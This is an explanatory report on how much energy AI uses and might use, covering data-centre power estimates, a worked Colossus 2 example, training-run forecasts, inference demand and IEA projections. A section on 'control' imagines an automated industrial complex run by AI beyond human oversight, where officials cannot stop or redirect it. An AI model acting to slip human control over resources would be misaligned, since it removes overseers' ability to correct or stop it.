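# When AI could command the resources of a national economy, and how much energy that would take

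## What economy-scale resource use means and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips in data centres, which are large buildings that hold thousands of servers and their cooling and electrical equipment. The biggest data centres now need about as much electricity as a city, and all the world's data centres together use roughly as much as Germany. Some forecasters expect AI to eventually run mines, factories and power stations, at first for human owners and alongside human workers, and later perhaps without needing either.

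Economy-scale resource use means that AI uses, directs or controls energy and industrial capacity comparable to a nation's. Using, directing and controlling are quite different, so a claim that AI "commands the resources of a nation" could refer to a country's worth of servers answering questions for office workers or to a country's worth of steelworks that no longer needs people.

### Units

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or delivers energy. Its unit is the watt; a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. Energy is power summed over time. A machine that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh). If it runs for a full year (8,760 hours), it uses 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

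Official statistics mostly give energy per year, while engineers and AI companies talk in gigawatts, so the conversion comes up constantly. The International Energy Agency, or IEA, an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025. As average power:

- 485 TWh = 485,000 GWh
- 485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 55.4 GW

Dividing terawatt-hours per year by 8.76 gives average power in gigawatts. For whole energy systems, statisticians prefer the exajoule (EJ), which is a billion billion joules; a joule is the energy of one watt for one second. An exajoule is about 278 TWh, so one exajoule a year averages 31.7 GW.

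Average power differs from capacity, which is the most that a site or plant can handle. The world's data centres have about 120 GW of capacity, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), an article in Hungarian on the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Their average power is 55 GW, so roughly half of the capacity is idle at a typical moment, though the two figures are about a year apart and builders added capacity in between. Capacity sits idle partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

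A power plant's capacity factor is the ratio of its average output to its maximum output. It is low for solar panels, which produce nothing at night. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports 511 GW of new solar capacity in 2025 and a rise in solar output of 650 TWh, which is an average of 74 GW. That is about one watt of average output for every seven watts of capacity. The ratio is only approximate, because panels installed in December 2025 produced almost nothing that year and panels installed in late 2024 account for part of the rise. Still, a "1 GW" solar farm and a "1 GW" data centre represent very different amounts of electricity.

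Primary energy is energy counted before conversion losses: the coal that goes into a power station, say, rather than the electricity that comes out.

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *r* per year has a doubling time of 0.69/*r* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Ordinary yearly growth *g*, written as a decimal, converts to a continuous rate of ln(1 + *g*). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.8% in 2027, and at that pace it would double in about 19 years. Data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, a doubling time of 4.4 years, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, a doubling time of 1.7 years. These doubling times describe growth in a single year and don't indicate how long that pace will last.

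### The scale of things

A single large data centre is at the small end of the scale. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026. New Carlisle, a site of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (1.04 GW), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

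| | Energy in a year | Average power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large data centre (New Carlisle, 2026) | – | about 1 GW at full load | Epoch AI |
| Poland, electricity | 179 TWh | 20 GW | Energy Institute |
| United Kingdom, electricity | 291 TWh | 33 GW | Energy Institute |
| All data centres, lower estimate | 485 TWh | 55 GW | IEA |
| Germany, electricity | 508 TWh | 58 GW | Energy Institute |
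| All data centres, higher estimate | 788 TWh | 90 GW | Energy Institute |
| United States, electricity | 4,772 TWh | 545 GW | Energy Institute |
| World, electricity | 32,202 TWh | 3.7 TW | Energy Institute |
| World, primary energy | 600 EJ | 19 TW | Energy Institute |

All rows except the first are for 2025, and the averages are converted from the annual totals. New Carlisle's gigawatt covers only its computing hardware. Epoch AI multiplies hardware power by about 1.2 for companies like Amazon to include cooling and other overheads. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

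The country rows show gross generation, which differs from consumption because of imports and exports, power stations' own use, and line losses. The IEA puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW. World generation is about 410 GW higher, a difference more than seven times the power drawn by all the world's data centres combined.

The two data-centre totals differ by more than 60%. The higher one comes from the data company S&P Global, whose analysts start from a database of sites, assume a running rate for each one, and add cooling, lighting and security. The agency's models start mainly from the number of servers sold each year, as Portfolio explains. Both totals are estimates, not meter readings. S&P's depends heavily on the assumed running rate, and because average use is perhaps half of capacity, that assumption could be far off.

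Data centres would have to double about 3.3 times from 55 GW, a factor of just under ten, to match the electricity supply of the United States. They would have to double six times to match world electricity generation and a little over eight times to match world primary energy. A forecast therefore depends far more on whether a doubling takes one year or five than on whether data centres stand at 55 GW or 90 GW today, a difference of less than one doubling.

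### Using, directing and controlling

Use is the simplest of the three to test. We can add up the average power of the hardware that runs AI, including cooling, and compare the total with the electricity use of a specific country. The choice of country matters because national electricity use varies widely. The United States, for example, uses 27 times as much as Poland.

AI directs production when it makes the operating decisions in plants that people own, such as what to make, where to send it and when to run each machine. The measure is then the energy and machinery it directs, and that energy can far exceed what its own chips use. If AI on a single 100-megawatt site scheduled every power station in Germany, it would direct 58 GW, about 580 times its own consumption. The energy accounts in the table have no column for energy directed in this way. A workable rule would be to count a plant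 as AI-directed if the AI's decisions normally take effect without a person reviewing them. The rule is harder to apply where a manager signs everything without reading it, which is probably how much of the handover to AI would happen.

Control is a stronger condition. AI controls an industrial base when it decides what the base is for and needs no human labour to keep it going. AI could meet one of these requirements without the other, though people tend to conflate them. The first is a matter of political power. The second is self-sufficiency, the ability to survive and grow indefinitely without human workers, and it depends on engineering and supply chains.

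A fleet of data centres that takes 10% of a national grid's electricity and serves human customers would be close to what America already has. American data centres used the equivalent of 7% of American generation in 2025, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 28/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Ten per cent of American generation would be about 54 GW, and only ten countries generate more than that. If the fleet runs AI, then the AI uses more electricity than most countries generate. A share of a grid is a poor measure of size, however, because 10% of Denmark's generation is only 0.4 GW, less than half of New Carlisle. The AI also directs very little, because customers ask for a translation or some computer code and decide for themselves what to do with it. It controls none of the resources it uses, since the servers would shut down if the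 customers stopped paying or the technicians stopped coming.

A manufacturing firm with an AI manager and human workers is nearly the reverse. The AI may use only a small fraction of one data centre's electricity while it directs the daily work of thousands of people and a great deal of machinery. If enough large firms worked this way, AI would direct resources at the scale of an economy. It still would not control them, because shareholders could replace the system and workers could walk out.

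The hardest case is a fully automated factory complex that belongs to a state. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects something like it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI would soon operate robots as well. He thinks a state with few people and an automated industry could then field more firepower than a far more populous rival without one. No human works in such a complex, and AI directs everything from hour to hour. But a ministry decides whether it makes artillery shells or houses, so the state, not the AI, controls it.

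That verdict holds only if the ministry can stop the complex, or turn it to a different purpose, even when that conflicts with the AI's plans. Legal ownership would mean little if the officials could not follow the production plans, learned of decisions after the fact and had nobody left who could run the plant by hand. State control is not reassuring in itself, either. Binder worries about this outcome because a government that does not need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers has much less reason to listen to them.

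The answer for a given year can depend on which sense is used. In 2025 the world's data centres used more electricity than the United Kingdom generated. They also used more than Germany on the higher estimate, but not on the lower one. Much of this computing was not AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the 93 purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite had reached about 17 GW of capacity by September 2026. Even at full capacity, these sites would use less than Poland's average of 20 GW, but AI also runs in ordinary data centres, so its total use could be above or below that figure.

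The British comparison also reverses if one uses primary energy instead of electricity, because the United Kingdom's whole energy supply averages about 200 GW, more than double even the higher data-centre figure. AI clearly does not yet control the resources of an economy. Binder, who expects very fast growth once AGI arrives, says that the factories and machines for automated production do not exist today.

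The mismatch could one day be reversed. A 5 GW industrial complex that needed no people and was not under human control would meet both conditions of control while using a quarter as much electricity as Poland generates. It would matter more than any data centre in the table, even though it would account for a tiny share of world energy use.

### Energy or GDP

Economists usually measure an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what it produces in a year. GDP works well when prices change slowly, but automation could make them change very fast and in opposite directions. Binder expects manufactured goods to become extremely cheap while services that still need a human become expensive by comparison.

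A toy economy shows why measures of economic growth can be a poor guide to physical production. In the first year it produces 100 machines and 100 haircuts, each at $1. A year later, automated factories make 1,000 machines at 10 cents each, and barbers, who are as scarce as before, give 100 haircuts at $5 each. In current dollars, output has tripled, from $200 to $600. To remove the effect of price changes, statisticians value both years at the same prices, but the result depends on which prices they choose. At the old prices, output has grown 5.5-fold, from $200 to $1,100. At the new prices, it has grown by 18%, from $510 to $600. The official US method takes the geometric mean of these two ratios, which is about 2.5. All of these figures are valid, but none shows that machine production rose tenfold. If each machine takes as much energy to build as before, the energy used to make machines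 also rose tenfold.

The main reason to measure resource use in energy is that a joule is the same size every year, and smelting, machining and hauling all take fairly stable amounts of energy. Binder's estimate of a doubling roughly every year is for physical output rather than GDP, because he argues that military strength, employment and material plenty depend on how much gets built, not on its price. Energy use tracks physical output reasonably well, and it can be measured even when nothing is sold. If an automated complex built machines only to expand itself, statisticians would have to invent a price for its output, but they could measure its power draw directly. Outsiders can also estimate power use. When Epoch AI lacks data on a site's chips, it infers the power from the cooling equipment visible from above.

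Energy is a sound measure of what AI takes from the rest of the economy, but it is close to useless as a measure of how much thinking AI does, because the energy needed per task changes so quickly. In the economy as a whole, efficiency changes slowly enough to correct for. Over the past 75 years world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, by the Energy Institute's count, so energy per unit of output fell by more than half, or about 1% a year. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold each year. At the same time, users have moved on to heavier work, such as video generation and long chains of autonomous steps, which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. A gigawatt of AI in 2026 therefore does far more work than a gigawatt did in 2024, or a different kind of work entirely.

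Energy use also fails to capture economic value that involves little physical production. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because the gains would fall mostly in knowledge-intensive services and in rich countries, where extra output needs little extra energy. If AI took over a large share of a country's office work, GDP, despite its faults, would reflect the change better than energy use would.

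Primary energy is the last measure that can mislead. Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* that about two-thirds of it is never put to use, since most of the energy in fossil fuels escapes as heat during combustion. Comparisons between sources are also distorted, because the Energy Institute counts nuclear power by the heat that goes into the plant but hydroelectric, wind and most solar power by the electricity that comes out. Although hydroelectric dams produced 57% more electricity than nuclear reactors in 2025, they appear in the primary-energy table at about half the size, 16 EJ against 31 EJ. Editions of the institute's review before 2025 avoided this by counting renewables as the amount of fuel they replaced, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in newer editions.

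An automated industry that ran on 545 GW of solar electricity, as much as the United States generates today, would add 545 GW to world primary energy. If it used the same amount of electricity from nuclear power, it would add about 1.65 TW. Comparisons are therefore reliable only when they compare electricity with electricity or, if primary energy is unavoidable, give the source of the power along with the total.

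## How much power it takes to train and run AI systems

Anyone who knows the number and type of AI chips in a data centre can estimate its power draw with a few multiplications. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. Each one shares a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking gear, which also draw power. The site needs further power for cooling, lighting and the equipment that converts incoming electricity to the voltages the chips use.

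Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the sites in its ranking, covers all this in two formulas. A third turns capacity into average draw:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Site power = IT power × peak PUE
- Average draw = site power × utilisation

IT power is the power the computing hardware uses, and the 1.14 accounts for hardware outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The yearly average is usually a little lower than the peak, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's sites averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025.

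### A worked example

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, it had to file a description of its business, and the filing gives both chip counts and power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first cluster there had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power", which the group takes to mean the AI servers alone. The rest follows from the formulas:

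- 210 MW ÷ 110,000 chips = 1.91 kW of server power per chip
- 1.91 kW × 1.14 = 2.18 kW of IT power per chip
- 2.18 kW × 1.4 = 3.05 kW of site power per chip
- 110,000 chips × 3.05 kW = 335 MW

The chip itself accounts for only about 1.25 kW of the 3.05 kW.

The filing's figure of 110,000 GB200s must refer to single GPUs, although a GB200 is a "superchip" that carries two. If the figure referred to superchips, there would be 220,000 GPUs, and the reported power would give each just 0.95 kW for itself and its share of the server. The GPU alone is rated at 1 kW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI.

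SpaceX has since added two more batches of a slightly newer chip, the GB300:

| | Chips | Server power | IT power | Site power (PUE of 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Early 2027 (projected) | – | – | 1,531 MW | 2,143 MW |

Epoch AI calculated the 946 MW by applying the formula to SpaceX's own figures, so its agreement with the formula proves little. The equipment at the site is a better check. The cooling units could support about 850 MW of computing hardware, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both are within about 10% of the estimate, which is as close as this method can get. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure.

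Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in November 2026. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that the local utility has since connected the site to its grid. Musk says the data centre exceeds 1.2 GW, but the utility did not confirm any capacity figure. His figure is close to the 1.3 GW in the table if it covers the whole site, but if it covers only computing hardware, 946 MW is about a fifth too low. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), but that covers all of the company's sites.

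The formula can also be used to check announcements. When Colossus 2 started up in January 2026, Musk spoke of 1 GW, but satellite images showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to *Spam и Gun Range* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The formula gives 335 MW for the chips there at the time. Musk now expects the site to have about 1.2 million chips of this generation by the end of 2026. At 2 kW of server power each, they would need 2.7 GW of IT power and about 3.8 GW in total. But Skidmore puts the site's capacity at only 1.7 GW once the next two buildings open, so either many of the chips will sit unused until more power is available, or they will arrive later than Musk says.

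Utilisation is the least certain part of these estimates, because companies seldom publish it. EPRI assumes 70% when it converts the world's AI electricity use into capacity. At that rate, Colossus 2 would draw about 0.93 GW on average, or 8 TWh a year. The IEA finds that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

### How much computing a watt buys

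Two sites with the same power can differ widely in how much computing they do. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the leading chip of the previous generation) that would match a site's peak speed. The figures below for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's page on that site, and the rest come from its *AI data centers updates* (2026).

| | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
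|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (Anthropic) | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | includes Nvidia B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | – | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | mostly Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle ranks first by power but has less computing capacity than Abilene or Colossus 2. Huawei's site in China needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing, so a gigawatt doesn't support the same amount of computing in China as in the United States. The last column mostly reflects the chips' specifications. Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its power, or its power from its chips, and has no measurements of the computing the chips actually do.

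Newer chips do more computing per watt, but estimates of the gain depend on which chips are included. EPRI finds a gain of 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips, with a confidence interval of 30–60%. Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023), whom EPRI cites, found 26% a year across 47 GPUs. The larger set gives a more precise estimate, but it includes many chips that no leading AI company would buy. Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 increased computing per watt by about 62% over two years, or 27% a year. At 33% a year, the midpoint of the two estimates, computing per watt doubles about every 2.4 years.

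Chips also do more computing per watt when they use less precise numbers. Developers long trained models with 16-bit numbers, and switching to 8-bit numbers can in theory double the computing per watt. In practice the gain may be smaller, because rounding errors can harm training or leave more of the hardware idle.

### The largest training run in 2030

A training run is a fixed quantity of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Dividing the operations by the number the hardware performs per joule gives the energy, and dividing the energy by the length of the run gives the power:

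- Power = training compute ÷ (efficiency × duration)

xAI's model Grok 3, from February 2025, is a good example. EPRI puts it at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on at least 100,000 H100s, over perhaps 120 days, in a data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Each chip then averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 39% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That fits the 30–40% that training runs typically achieve, although the estimate of total compute may itself start from the chips and the running time.

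At full power for 120 days, the run would have used 0.43 TWh. Poland generates that much electricity in less than a day, so a single training run uses little energy by national standards. Supplying the power is harder, because one customer needs hundreds of megawatts in one place, and the next run needs more than twice as much.

The power a training run draws equals its compute divided by the product of its efficiency and its length, so the yearly growth factors combine in the same way. If training compute quadruples each year, efficiency improves by 40% and runs get 26% longer, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.27. This is close to the observed growth in the power of the largest runs, which was about 2.2 times a year from 2018 to 2025.

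For its forecast, published in August 2025, EPRI asked how each of the three would change:

| Growth per year | Past | Assumed to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) |
| Efficiency | 1.26–1.40× | 1.33–1.52× |
| Length of run | 1.26–1.50× | 1.10–1.20× |
| Power | about 2.2× | 2.2–2.9× |

EPRI assumed compute would keep growing at its past rate because more compute has reliably produced better models and investment was large enough to pay for it. It raised its range for efficiency gains to allow for the switch to 8-bit numbers. That switch doubles efficiency, which, spread over five years, adds about 15% a year to the 33% from better chips.

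The forecast is above the historical trend because of its assumption about how long training runs last. Many recent runs lasted about 100 days, and the longest that a developer has disclosed for a large model lasted 180. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) calculated that no run should exceed 14 or 15 months, since a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model. Competition probably sets a tighter limit, because AI companies release new models every few months. If runs can't get much longer, the extra compute has to come from bigger clusters, which need more power.

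EPRI drew growth rates at random from these ranges many times. Its central result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, it projected 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. (Five full years of growth from exactly 100 MW would give 5–21 GW, so the trend line probably starts slightly lower.) In 2030, one training run would draw between a fifth and four-fifths of Poland's average electricity generation.

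The main weakness is that the three growth rates affect one another, as EPRI acknowledges. A company that can't run its cluster for longer might build a bigger one, but it might also settle for less compute, which would slow the growth of compute and leave the growth of power about the same. A breakthrough in efficiency could also go into larger runs instead of reducing power use. And EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity. For these reasons, the lower half of its range is more plausible than the upper half.

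### How the forecast has held up

Developers rarely disclose how much power a training run used, so the best test of the forecasts is the size of the data centres. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If chips become 26–40% more energy-efficient each year, this implies that power grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year, which is within the forecast range. The growth in capacity is a little slower than EPRI's central assumptions require. For training compute to grow 4.2-fold a year while runs get 10–20% longer, clusters would need to grow 3.5- to 3.8-fold.

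Measured by power, the growth rate is slightly higher. Colossus 2's predecessor, where xAI trained Grok 3, had a peak capacity of about 150 MW in its first form in September 2024. The highest capacity of any site in the November 2026 ranking was about 1.3 GW, including cooling. That is a nearly ninefold increase in 26 months, or 2.7 times a year. The two growth rates differ partly because the 2024 figure seems to allow less for cooling and other overheads.

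But the size of a data center doesn't show how much power its largest training run used, because several users may share the site. Colossus 2 has at least three: SpaceX's own AI unit, Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes coding software. Most of the recent jump in revenue at SpaceX's AI business came from renting out its computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The forecast implies that the largest training run will draw roughly 330–490 MW by the middle of 2026, or between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of Colossus 2's capacity. The site could house such a run, but it isn't known whether anyone has done one there.

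One of the forecast's assumptions needs revision. When EPRI wrote it, most recent models had been trained with 16-bit numbers, and EPRI spread the efficiency gain from switching to 8-bit numbers over five years. Epoch AI now believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. If so, developers have already made most of that gain, and efficiency will grow at closer to 33% a year than 52% unless they switch to numbers with even fewer bits. By EPRI's formula, power would then grow faster from here, though from a lower starting point than if developers had never switched.

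Some developers have matched earlier models with far less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 MW of power and about a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3 405B, and V3 matched or beat the older model on standard tests. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by EPRI, estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. On that estimate, and with chips also improving, the power needed to reproduce an existing model falls by about three-quarters each year.

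The forecast is about the largest run, not the cheapest way to reach a given level, so such savings do not refute it. In the past, developers used them to get better models from even more compute, and American companies increased their AI spending after DeepSeek's success. But the savings do show how the forecast could fail. If a company finds that its next model can be both better and smaller, it doesn't need to fill a gigawatt site with a single run. It can use the chips for customers and experiments instead, in which case sites would keep growing even though the largest run did not.

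Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. They gain more than earlier models did from extra computation during use, so a developer might put more power into inference and less into training. EPRI still expected training to keep growing, because reasoning models need a further stage of training that also improves with scale.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so a utility can no longer infer the size of the largest site from the size of the largest run. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and it has reportedly built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites must constantly exchange updates so that they all train the same version of the model. Signals travel fast enough for this even over thousands of miles, but the delay makes training somewhat less efficient, and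 the links need a great deal of optical fibre. Companies still build giant single sites, perhaps because they have not yet used up the places with good grid connections.

Sites under construction make the low end of the 2030 range plausible. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's data, should reach 2.26 GW of IT power in 2028, or 2.7 GW with cooling. Two sites of that size, linked together, would exceed 4 GW. A developer would need more than the five largest planned sites combined to reach 16 GW. Those five come to about 9 GW of IT power, or 11–13 GW with cooling. More large sites could still appear by 2030, because Epoch AI mostly lists projects no more than two or three years ahead.

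Cost also makes 16 GW less likely than 4 GW. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of site power costs about $30 billion to build and equip, so a cluster for the largest run would cost $120 billion at 4 GW and $480 billion at 16 GW. The biggest technology companies together spent just over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. One company could perhaps fund a $120 billion cluster, but a $480 billion cluster would cost more than all of these companies' capital projects in 2025 combined.

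### The power used to answer requests

Training ends after a few months, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. According to Epoch AI, AI's power demand divides roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. With that split, a developer whose largest training run draws 1 GW would need about 3 GW in total.

In the worked example, a chip at Colossus 2 accounts for 3.05 kW of site power, so a request that occupied one whole chip for one second would use 3,050 joules, or 0.85 watt-hours (Wh). Real requests can use less, because a server handles many at once, or more, because a large model runs on several chips.

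A simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time, according to the IEA. For a 100-watt television and a ten-second answer, that would be less than 0.3 Wh. The IEA also calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. That is an average of under 0.46 GW, about half of what Colossus 2 probably draws.

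Inference would need very little power if people only made simple queries, but reasoning models and agents require much more computation. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working that the user never reads, and the servers have to compute every one. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, with more computation at each step.

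These uses can raise total energy even while every kind of task gets cheaper. Suppose that users send 1,000 simple queries, each of which takes one unit of energy, for a total of 1,000 units. A year later a simple query takes a tenth of a unit. Users still send 1,000 requests, but ten of them are now agent tasks that each take 1,000 times as much energy as a simple query:

- 990 simple queries × 0.1 units = 99 units
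- 10 agent tasks × 100 units = 1,000 units
- Total = 1,099 units

The energy used for each kind of task fell by 90%, but total energy use rose by 10% because 1% of requests now use 90% of the energy.

Something like this seems to be happening. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The IEA reports a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, and if that applied to everything these data centres did, they would have done about 15 times as much work as the year before. The major providers reported three times as many active users, which leaves about five times as much work per user. This estimate is rough because these data centres also train models, and the tenfold gain may not apply to training or to the newest kinds of task.

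More inference also gives developers a reason to train more. A better-trained model can often reach the same answer with less computation per request, so extra training saves a company more when it expects more requests. EPRI cites a simplified model of this trade-off in which a company does best by spending about the same on training and inference.

### The power needed to replace human thought

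Energy per request does not show how much power AI would need to do a country's mental work, since nobody knows how many requests make up a job. Another approach is to start from the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report on how much computation would match it, put forward 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 1 petaFLOP per second (PFLOP/s), as probably enough. Binder combines this with a current eight-chip server that performs about 30 PFLOP/s and draws about 12 kW. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a server can work all of them:

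- 2,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = 0.23, so one worker needs 0.23 PFLOP/s on average
- 30 PFLOP/s ÷ 0.23 PFLOP/s = about 130 workers per server
- 12 kW ÷ 130 workers = about 92 W per worker
- 160 million workers × 92 W = about 15 GW

There are about 160 million people at work in the United States. On this estimate, AI could do all of their thinking with three-quarters of the electricity that Poland generates. (Physical work would also need robots.)

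Carlsmith was far from certain about the brain, and his plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Power rises in direct proportion:

| Computation to match a brain | Power per worker | Power for 160 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 0.9 W | 0.15 GW |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 92 W | 15 GW |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 9.2 kW | 1.5 TW |

Part of one existing data centre would be enough to run the workforce at the low end, but at the high end the same workforce would need nearly three times as much electricity as the United States generates. The choice of brain estimate therefore affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

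The central figure of 15 GW is also somewhat low even under its own assumptions, because the 12 kW it uses covers the server but not the rest of the site. A chip at Colossus 2 has a peak speed of about 5 PFLOP/s and uses 3.05 kW with all overheads. At that rate, each worker would need about 140 W and the whole workforce 22 GW. Chips also run well below their peak speed. At 35% of peak, as in training, each worker would need about 400 W and the workforce about 64 GW.

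The calculation spreads the work evenly over day and night, which suits research or accounting better than answering customers' calls. If AI had to work the same hours as the people it replaced, the country would need 4.4 times as many servers, though they would draw less power when idle.

Colossus 2 shows why comparisons between computing hardware and brains need caution. Its chips perform about 2.2 million PFLOP/s at peak, which on Carlsmith's central estimate matches the brains of almost ten million full-time workers, but no one thinks it does the work of ten million people. Either the brain does more computation than he supposed, or today's AI uses computation less well than the brain does, or AI lacks some abilities that more computation would not supply. No one has yet written a program as good as the brain, so his estimate is best read as the hardware that might be enough to run one.

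Efficiency gains would gradually shrink even the high estimate. If only the chips improved, at 33% a year, the power needed would fall from 1.5 TW to 15 GW in about 16 years. If the energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, the same drop would take two years. But much of that decline comes from better software, and such savings may not continue or extend to work that AI cannot yet do.

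## Forecasts of total electricity demand from AI

The IEA projects in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the world's data centres will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Their average power draw would rise from 55 GW to 108 GW, or about 14% a year. The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres would use just under 3% of the total.

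AI accounts for about two-thirds of the growth. The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres (those with large numbers of AI chips) to more than triple to about 465 TWh, which implies that they used less than 155 TWh in 2025. A chart in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a set of slides by the IEA's Kauf (2026), shows conventional data centres growing by 40%, which would put the AI-focused ones at about 140 TWh in 2025. A rounded figure of 150 TWh, or 17 GW on average, is close enough for most purposes.

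The agency's projection depends mainly on growth slowing down. Going from 150 TWh to 465 TWh in five years takes growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate of 50%. If these data centres' electricity use kept growing at 50% a year, it would reach about 1,140 TWh in 2030, more than the agency projects for all data centres.

The agency expects the slowdown because it bases its forecast on how much electricity will be used by the servers that manufacturers ship each year and plan to ship over the next five years. In the central projection, yearly shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, in line with the chip industry's plans. By 2030, data centres would be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting the power used for cooling.

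An advantage of this method is that it doesn't count electricity for servers that can't be built. The tightest limit is currently high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. The IEA cites analysts who think current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to start up, so more money can't fix the shortage quickly. The method is much less reliable beyond the five years that the industry plans for, and if chipmakers misjudge how much their customers will buy, the agency's forecast of electricity demand will be wrong too.

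### The range of cases

The IEA has four cases for data centres:

- **Base:** the central projection of 950 TWh in 2030.
- **Lift-Off:** companies adopt AI faster, and suppliers gradually clear the shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections.
- **Headwinds:** companies adopt AI more slowly, it earns less than investors hoped, and local constraints delay construction.
- **High Efficiency:** people want as much AI as in the Base Case, but smaller and better models meet that demand with less electricity.

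In the 2025 edition, data-centre electricity use triples by 2030 in the Lift-Off Case. The agency has since moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case for the next few years because of the shortages. It also says growth after 2030 could be faster than it now projects, once new factories and power equipment are available.

The IEA raised its central forecast for 2030 only slightly between 2025 and 2026, from 945 to 950 TWh, as *The IEA Weighs in* points out. Its author, who writes as currentclimatedp, was a peer reviewer of the first edition. Growth in 2025 also matched the agency's projection, though one year is a short test.

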